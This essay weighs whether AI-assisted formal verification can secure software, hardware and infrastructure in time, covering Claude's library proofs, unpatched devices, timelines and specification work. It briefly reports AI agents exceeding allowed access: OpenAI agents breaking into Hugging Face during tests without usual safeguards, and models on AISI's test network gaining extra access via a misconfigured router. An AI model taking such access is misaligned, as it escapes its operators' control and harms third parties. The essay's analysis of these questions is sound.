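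Nobody seems to have measured what share of the world's important software is formally verified. In the largest recent effort, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove that 123 open-source libraries can't crash under stated conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a response to AI that can easily find and exploit bugs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

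Anthropic had used Claude to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws by May, five months before it published those proofs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). That is at least eight times as many projects as Claude later wrote proofs for, even though the proofs cover only some kinds of bug.

Stronger proofs take longer. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's encryption took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's Punjabi-language report from November 2026, while an expert team would normally need years. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure. At four weeks each, one team would need about 77 years to verify 1,000 libraries, and 77 teams could do it in a year. The world could afford 77 teams, but nobody has yet organised work on that scale.

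### Why would a cheap proof go unused?

A proof about a program protects people only if they run that program. Many supermarkets control their refrigeration with the XWEB EVO, a device whose maker stopped releasing fixes for it in March 2026. Clubic reports that VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the device and detected the first attempt to exploit one within 1 hour and 40 minutes of their appearance in an American database. An AI might help engineers write a verified replacement in weeks, but the old device would keep running in each supermarket until somebody replaced it.

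Even ordinary security fixes don't reach everyone. Microsoft now provides them for Windows 10 only to users who sign up for an extended programme. In September, Windows 10 accounted for about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in India, according to NDTV.

Programmers are also adding new unverified code quickly, much of it written with AI, so the verified share of all software could fall even as the number of verified programs rises. Kara Sprague, who runs the security company HackerOne, argues in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that the world's technology is less secure overall than it was a year ago.

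Replacing hardware takes longer still. Omohundro and Goldhaber write in their post that replacing insecure hardware will be a much larger project than replacing insecure software. In the discussion under the post, Omohundro cites a flaw called Sinkclose, which affects AMD processors going back to 2006. A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. If it doesn't, better software may not help, and the owner may have to buy a new machine.

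People can also connect verified parts incorrectly. A security company helped build AISI's test network and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, but a misconfigured router still gave the models extra access. Proofs about each program on the network might not have revealed this. Somebody would have had to write a specification for the whole network. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws by testing. He has a commercial interest in testing, but the two methods do catch different mistakes.

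Verification is easier where an agreed standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Most companies have no such document for their own software, so their staff would first have to agree on what the software should do. Companies may also hesitate to change verified code. According to Inc. Russia, Apple verified a library of cryptographic software but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long. AI should reduce the time needed for proofs, but it won't necessarily speed up approvals.

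The shortage of skilled people is easing. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says that coding agents are beginning to lower the skill barrier, though teams still have to review the specifications. It places TLA+, a specification language that Amazon has used to check its systems, in its "Assess" category, for tools worth exploring. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify the seL4 kernel, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. A company that needs fewer proof experts may therefore still need people who can judge specifications.

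### Five to ten years, or one disaster?

The commenter estimated that the work would take at least five to ten years and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful help from AI. The estimate covered chips and physical systems as well as software.

Goldhaber and Omohundro had cited a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. Even if the plan had started when the comment was written, in August 2024, and taken only the commenter's minimum of five years, it would have finished in August 2029, around when superhuman AI was forecast to arrive. Nobody has begun an effort of that size. If one began in January 2027, five years would run to the end of 2031.

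Omohundro replied that if AI advanced that quickly, AI would do most of the work. This prediction has held up well for software. He admitted that the biggest uncertainty was how people would react, and he expected large changes only after AI had caused disasters. He also pointed out how quickly technology companies had built data centres once they believed they needed them.

The events of 2026 are a partial test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during security tests without the usual safeguards, Business Standard reports. Later in the year, an AI-powered hack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to Engadget. Both incidents were serious, but far smaller than the collapse of a power grid or banking system that Goldhaber and Omohundro had in mind.

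Most of the response to the wider threat has been faster patching. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to redo risk assessments made in 2025 or earlier and to take outdated systems offline. Investors have also put $70 million into &Truth and $295 million into Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, according to Inc. Russia. So the threat has increased the supply of verification tools, but there is little sign yet that most software buyers demand proofs, though a larger disaster might change that.

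If people wait for a disaster before acting, though, the help will be late for that disaster. We can recover from many hacks by restoring the data and replacing the program, so years of better protection might follow one bad attack, but we can't recover from a pandemic this way.

Slowing AI down would also give people more time. Omohundro supported a pause in principle but thought it would add only a little time, which people would then have to use to build verified systems. Another commenter replied that extra time would help even if the pause didn't last. A longer gap between dangerous AI and verified infrastructure is a reason to want both more time and faster work.

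### What should we call an AI like this?

In 2026, OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while the best agent in the Vero test left 16 of 43 small software repositories unfinished. A system like this is too strong at mathematics to be "near-term AI" as people pictured it in 2024, but it isn't AGI if it fails at work that a human expert could finish. Metz reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove mathematics, partly because software is much messier.

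The contrast somewhat exaggerates the gap. The Vero agents used older models and had only 90 minutes per repository, while the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had eleven days. A newer model with more time would probably finish more repositories. But some gap would probably remain, since even the Signal project needed specialists to decide what to prove.

Whether Dickson is right that AI's help with formal verification must wait for superintelligence depends on how superintelligence is defined. No AI in 2026 meets his own strict definition, which covers nearly every field, yet AI already materially helps with proofs and many software specifications. By that definition, his claim is false for those tasks. It could still be true of his harder examples, such as predicting what a new virus will do to a human body.

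Under a loose definition, an AI far better than the best experts in one important field would count as superintelligent. The best AI provers might then qualify, and help with proofs would have come with superintelligence. But Dickson's conclusion that this is too late would no longer follow, because an AI that is superhuman only at proofs isn't the all-round superintelligence he fears. People also already use such systems to check encryption.

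Comparing particular abilities is more useful. For software, we can ask whether AI gets better at proving programs secure before it gets better at breaking into them. Both abilities improved enormously in 2026, with breaking in slightly ahead, but the use of proofs lags far behind. For biology, we would compare AI's ability to help design a dangerous virus with people's ability to prove that a DNA synthesizer won't make one. AI can already design proteins that bind to chosen targets, but nobody is close to a general proof of safety for new sequences.

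### Prepare for better tools, or do something else?

Goldhaber and Omohundro recommend preparing for the AI tools of the near future instead of putting most of the effort into building systems with today's tools. Suppose a waterworks needs four months to measure its equipment and agree on a specification, and eight months to write and verify the software. Suppose also that new tools will arrive in four months and cut those eight months to one.

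- If the staff start now and ignore the new tools, they finish in twelve months.
- If they do nothing until the tools arrive, they finish in nine.
- If they measure the equipment and write the specification while they wait, they finish in five.

The best way to prepare is to start early on the work that AI will speed up least. A commenter with experience in cryptography warned that researchers in that field had needed decades to formally define ideas much simpler than those Omohundro wants to specify. Even starting now may not leave enough time for work that hard, and waiting would leave less.

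The waterworks staff shouldn't put off proof entirely, though. The seL4 project showed that a specification probably contains mistakes if nobody has tried to prove anything about it. Since proof attempts now take little effort, the staff could make them as they write the specification and repeat them when better tools arrive.

Hatfield-Dodds strongly supports research on guaranteed safe AI as one part of a varied portfolio, but would give more weight to other safety work. Hatfield-Dodds declined to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, objecting that it dismissed other approaches too readily, including experiments and tests that could be combined with formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds suggests the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist whose legitimate research might look dangerous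 to a crude rule. Better provers seem unlikely to help with writing such a specification.

Ammann also wants a portfolio, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to spend on each part. The evidence favours spending on specifications now for encryption, network software and simple industrial controllers, where a proof would prevent real attacks and people can state what the system should do. Tests, monitoring and limits on access are a better use of the next few years for chatbots and unfamiliar viruses, because nobody knows how to write the specification or the model that a proof would need.

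Some systems need protection before any proof could be ready. A supermarket with an old XWEB EVO should take it off the open internet today and plan to replace it, as Clubic advises. The replacement's designers could start by writing down what it must never do, such as switch off the freezers at an unauthorized user's command.
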